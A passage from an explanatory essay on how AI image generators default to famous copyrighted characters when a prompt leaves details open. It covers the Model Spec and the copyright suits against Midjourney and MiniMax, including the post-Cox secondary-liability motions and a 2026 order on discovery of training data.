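The same rule applies to famous characters. A service that steers "video game plumber" away from Mario is filling in a detail the user left open. But if the user asked for a red cap and the service removes it because red caps are associated with Mario, it is overriding the request. PREGen's output matches users' descriptions less closely, which suggests that this can happen, although copyright may sometimes justify overriding a request.

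### What companies publish about defaults

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The versions published in 2025 rank instructions by authority. OpenAI reserves some rules for itself, lets developers who build on its models change others, and lets users change others still. Guidelines, the lowest level, include most defaults of style. A model can set them aside when the context suggests that the user wants something else.

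When a request is unclear, the document favours making a reasonable attempt and stating the assumptions, or asking a clarifying question if the uncertainty matters enough. This is similar to weighing the value of a question against the trouble of answering it.

Publishing such rules lets users compare a model's behaviour with what the company intended. But the Model Spec mostly sets out principles. It doesn't list the names a model tends to give its characters or which plumber it will probably draw, and OpenAI may not know many of these defaults until somebody counts how often they appear in the model's output.

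### The case against Midjourney

In June 2025, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney over pictures of their characters. Many of the examples in their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) came from prompts that named the character. But the prompt "Superhero fight scene" returned Spider-Man, who belongs to Disney's Marvel, and "Pixar" alone returned Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.* Warner Bros. sued Midjourney that September. Its lawyers allege that "classic comic book superhero battle" produces figures such as Superman, Batman and the Flash, according to Value The Markets' *Warner Bros. sues Midjourney for AI-generated images*.

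These examples show that a model can return a famous character even when the prompt contains nothing specific to that character. They don't show how often this happens, because the studios chose them for a lawsuit.

The studios mainly claim direct infringement, alleging that Midjourney itself made unlawful copies, both in training and in the pictures it generated. Earlier suits against AI developers mostly concerned training, as Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) points out. In case Midjourney argues that its subscribers make the pictures, the studios also claim secondary infringement, which would make the company liable for their infringement.

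The secondary claim has two parts. Vicarious liability depends on whether Midjourney could control the infringement and profited from it. Contributory liability, as the studios plead it, depends on whether Midjourney knowingly contributed to the infringement or encouraged it. To show control, Disney and Universal argue that Midjourney chooses its training data, can reject prompts, and already has filters for violence and nudity. A developer or a deploying company can change a default by largely the same means.

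In its answer to the complaint, Midjourney (2025) describes its service as a tool that makes pictures "only at the direction of its users". Its terms forbid users to infringe other people's rights. Midjourney argues that it can't know whether a picture infringes copyright unless it hears from the copyright owner and learns how the user is using the picture, since fan art, experiments and social criticism can all be lawful. It also maintains that training on copyrighted pictures is fair use, an exception in American copyright law.

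Midjourney has also tried to use the studios' own conduct against them. Dozens of its subscribers have email addresses at the studios, and the law firm Sterne Kessler lists "unclean hands" among the company's defences, based on the studios' use of Midjourney and their own AI training.

### The 2026 motions

In March 2026, the US Supreme Court limited the secondary liability of internet providers in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. The same studios have sued the Chinese AI company MiniMax, whose affiliate Nanonoble relied on the decision in its own defence. According to AI Law Wiki's *News Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026), Nanonoble argued that contributory liability requires either a service tailored to infringement or active steps to induce it.

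Midjourney made a similar argument in July, when it asked the court to reject the contributory claim without a trial. It argued that no evidence showed it had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). OpenAI had already used this strategy successfully, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026).

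The studios responded in August that Midjourney had not addressed vicarious liability, and that they had made many allegations that the company intended to promote infringement (MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026)). Midjourney replied that the law requires "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement, and that the studios had not described any. Judge Kronstadt had not ruled on the motion by mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Even if Midjourney wins the motion, the direct infringement claim will remain.

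The case against MiniMax, whose Hailuo AI makes pictures and short videos, raises similar questions. On 22 May 2026, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss it, writing that the movie studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement" (MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026)). The ruling lets the claims proceed but doesn't decide whether MiniMax infringed.

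Disney had generated 52 of the disputed videos itself, and Nanonoble argued that a copyright owner can't infringe its own copyright. That argument would have made it hard to sue over any model's defaults, because outsiders could hardly show what a model tends to draw without generating samples themselves. But the judge accepted samples made by the studios' lawyers as plausible evidence that Hailuo readily produces infringing pictures when prompted, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026).

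The contributory claim survived because of MiniMax's advertising. The company called Hailuo a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and promoted it with AI-generated pictures of the studios' characters. The judge regarded this as active steps to induce infringement.

Midjourney's position may be stronger. It denies using the characters in its marketing, while the studios point to its public Explore page, which displays subscribers' pictures of the characters. A court's treatment of that page may depend on how closely the court examines individual features. In a case against the chip company NVIDIA, a court let a contributory infringement claim proceed because of particular scripts for downloading a dataset that contained copyrighted books, rather than because of the wider software toolkit, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*.

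### Can users be to blame for a character they did not request?

Midjourney's defence that its service is a tool is strongest when a user asks for Darth Vader by name. It is much weaker for the prompt "Superhero fight scene", because the user didn't specify which superheroes to draw, and calling the service a tool doesn't explain why it drew Spider-Man.

Users decide what to do with a picture, and Midjourney's terms make them responsible for everything they generate. Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back* warns that people could infringe copyright unintentionally by publishing a character they never requested. Anyone who recognises Spider-Man can avoid publishing him, but a user may not recognise a minor character from an old cartoon, and can't check the training data to find where the design came from. It is hard to see why an ordinary user should be expected to identify infringing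 pictures without notice if Midjourney can't be.

Midjourney responded to the prompt "Superhero fight scene" with Spider-Man, whom the user hadn't requested. This supports the studios' claim of direct infringement, because it suggests that Midjourney's system, not the user, selected the protected design. It is poor evidence that Midjourney encouraged users to infringe, since this user may not have wanted Spider-Man. Prompts that name a character are better evidence of encouragement. A win for Midjourney on contributory liability would therefore do little to weaken the direct infringement claim based on this example.

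Many prompts fall between these cases. Disney and Universal cite one by Marcus and Southen, "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls", which returned Universal's Minions. The prompt names no character, but it describes the Minions so well that the user may have wanted them. The user's share of the responsibility should depend on how much of the character the prompt described, and there is no reliable way to measure that yet.

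The studios also object that Midjourney's pictures often contain details the prompt didn't specify. This is weak evidence by itself, since every picture contains details its prompt leaves out. The evidence is stronger if the added costume or accessories match a studio's designs.

Making companies responsible for their defaults could make it legally risky to filter content. The studios cite Midjourney's filters for nudity and violence as proof that it could have blocked their characters too. Sterne Kessler calls this a possible "Catch-22", because moderating one kind of content may expose a company to liability for another. A court could reduce this problem by asking what a company could reasonably have done, whether or not it already had filters.

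The Midjourney case may at least reveal where the company's defaults come from. On 29 September 2026, a magistrate judge approved an agreement under which Midjourney must copy all the pictures and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. PayAuthors reports that the copy must include the captions. The experts could therefore count how many of the pictures captioned with words like "superhero" and "fight" show Spider-Man. If most of them do, his appearance when the user didn't ask for him probably reflects the data that Midjourney chose. If few do, the more likely cause is something Midjourney did in training or sampling.
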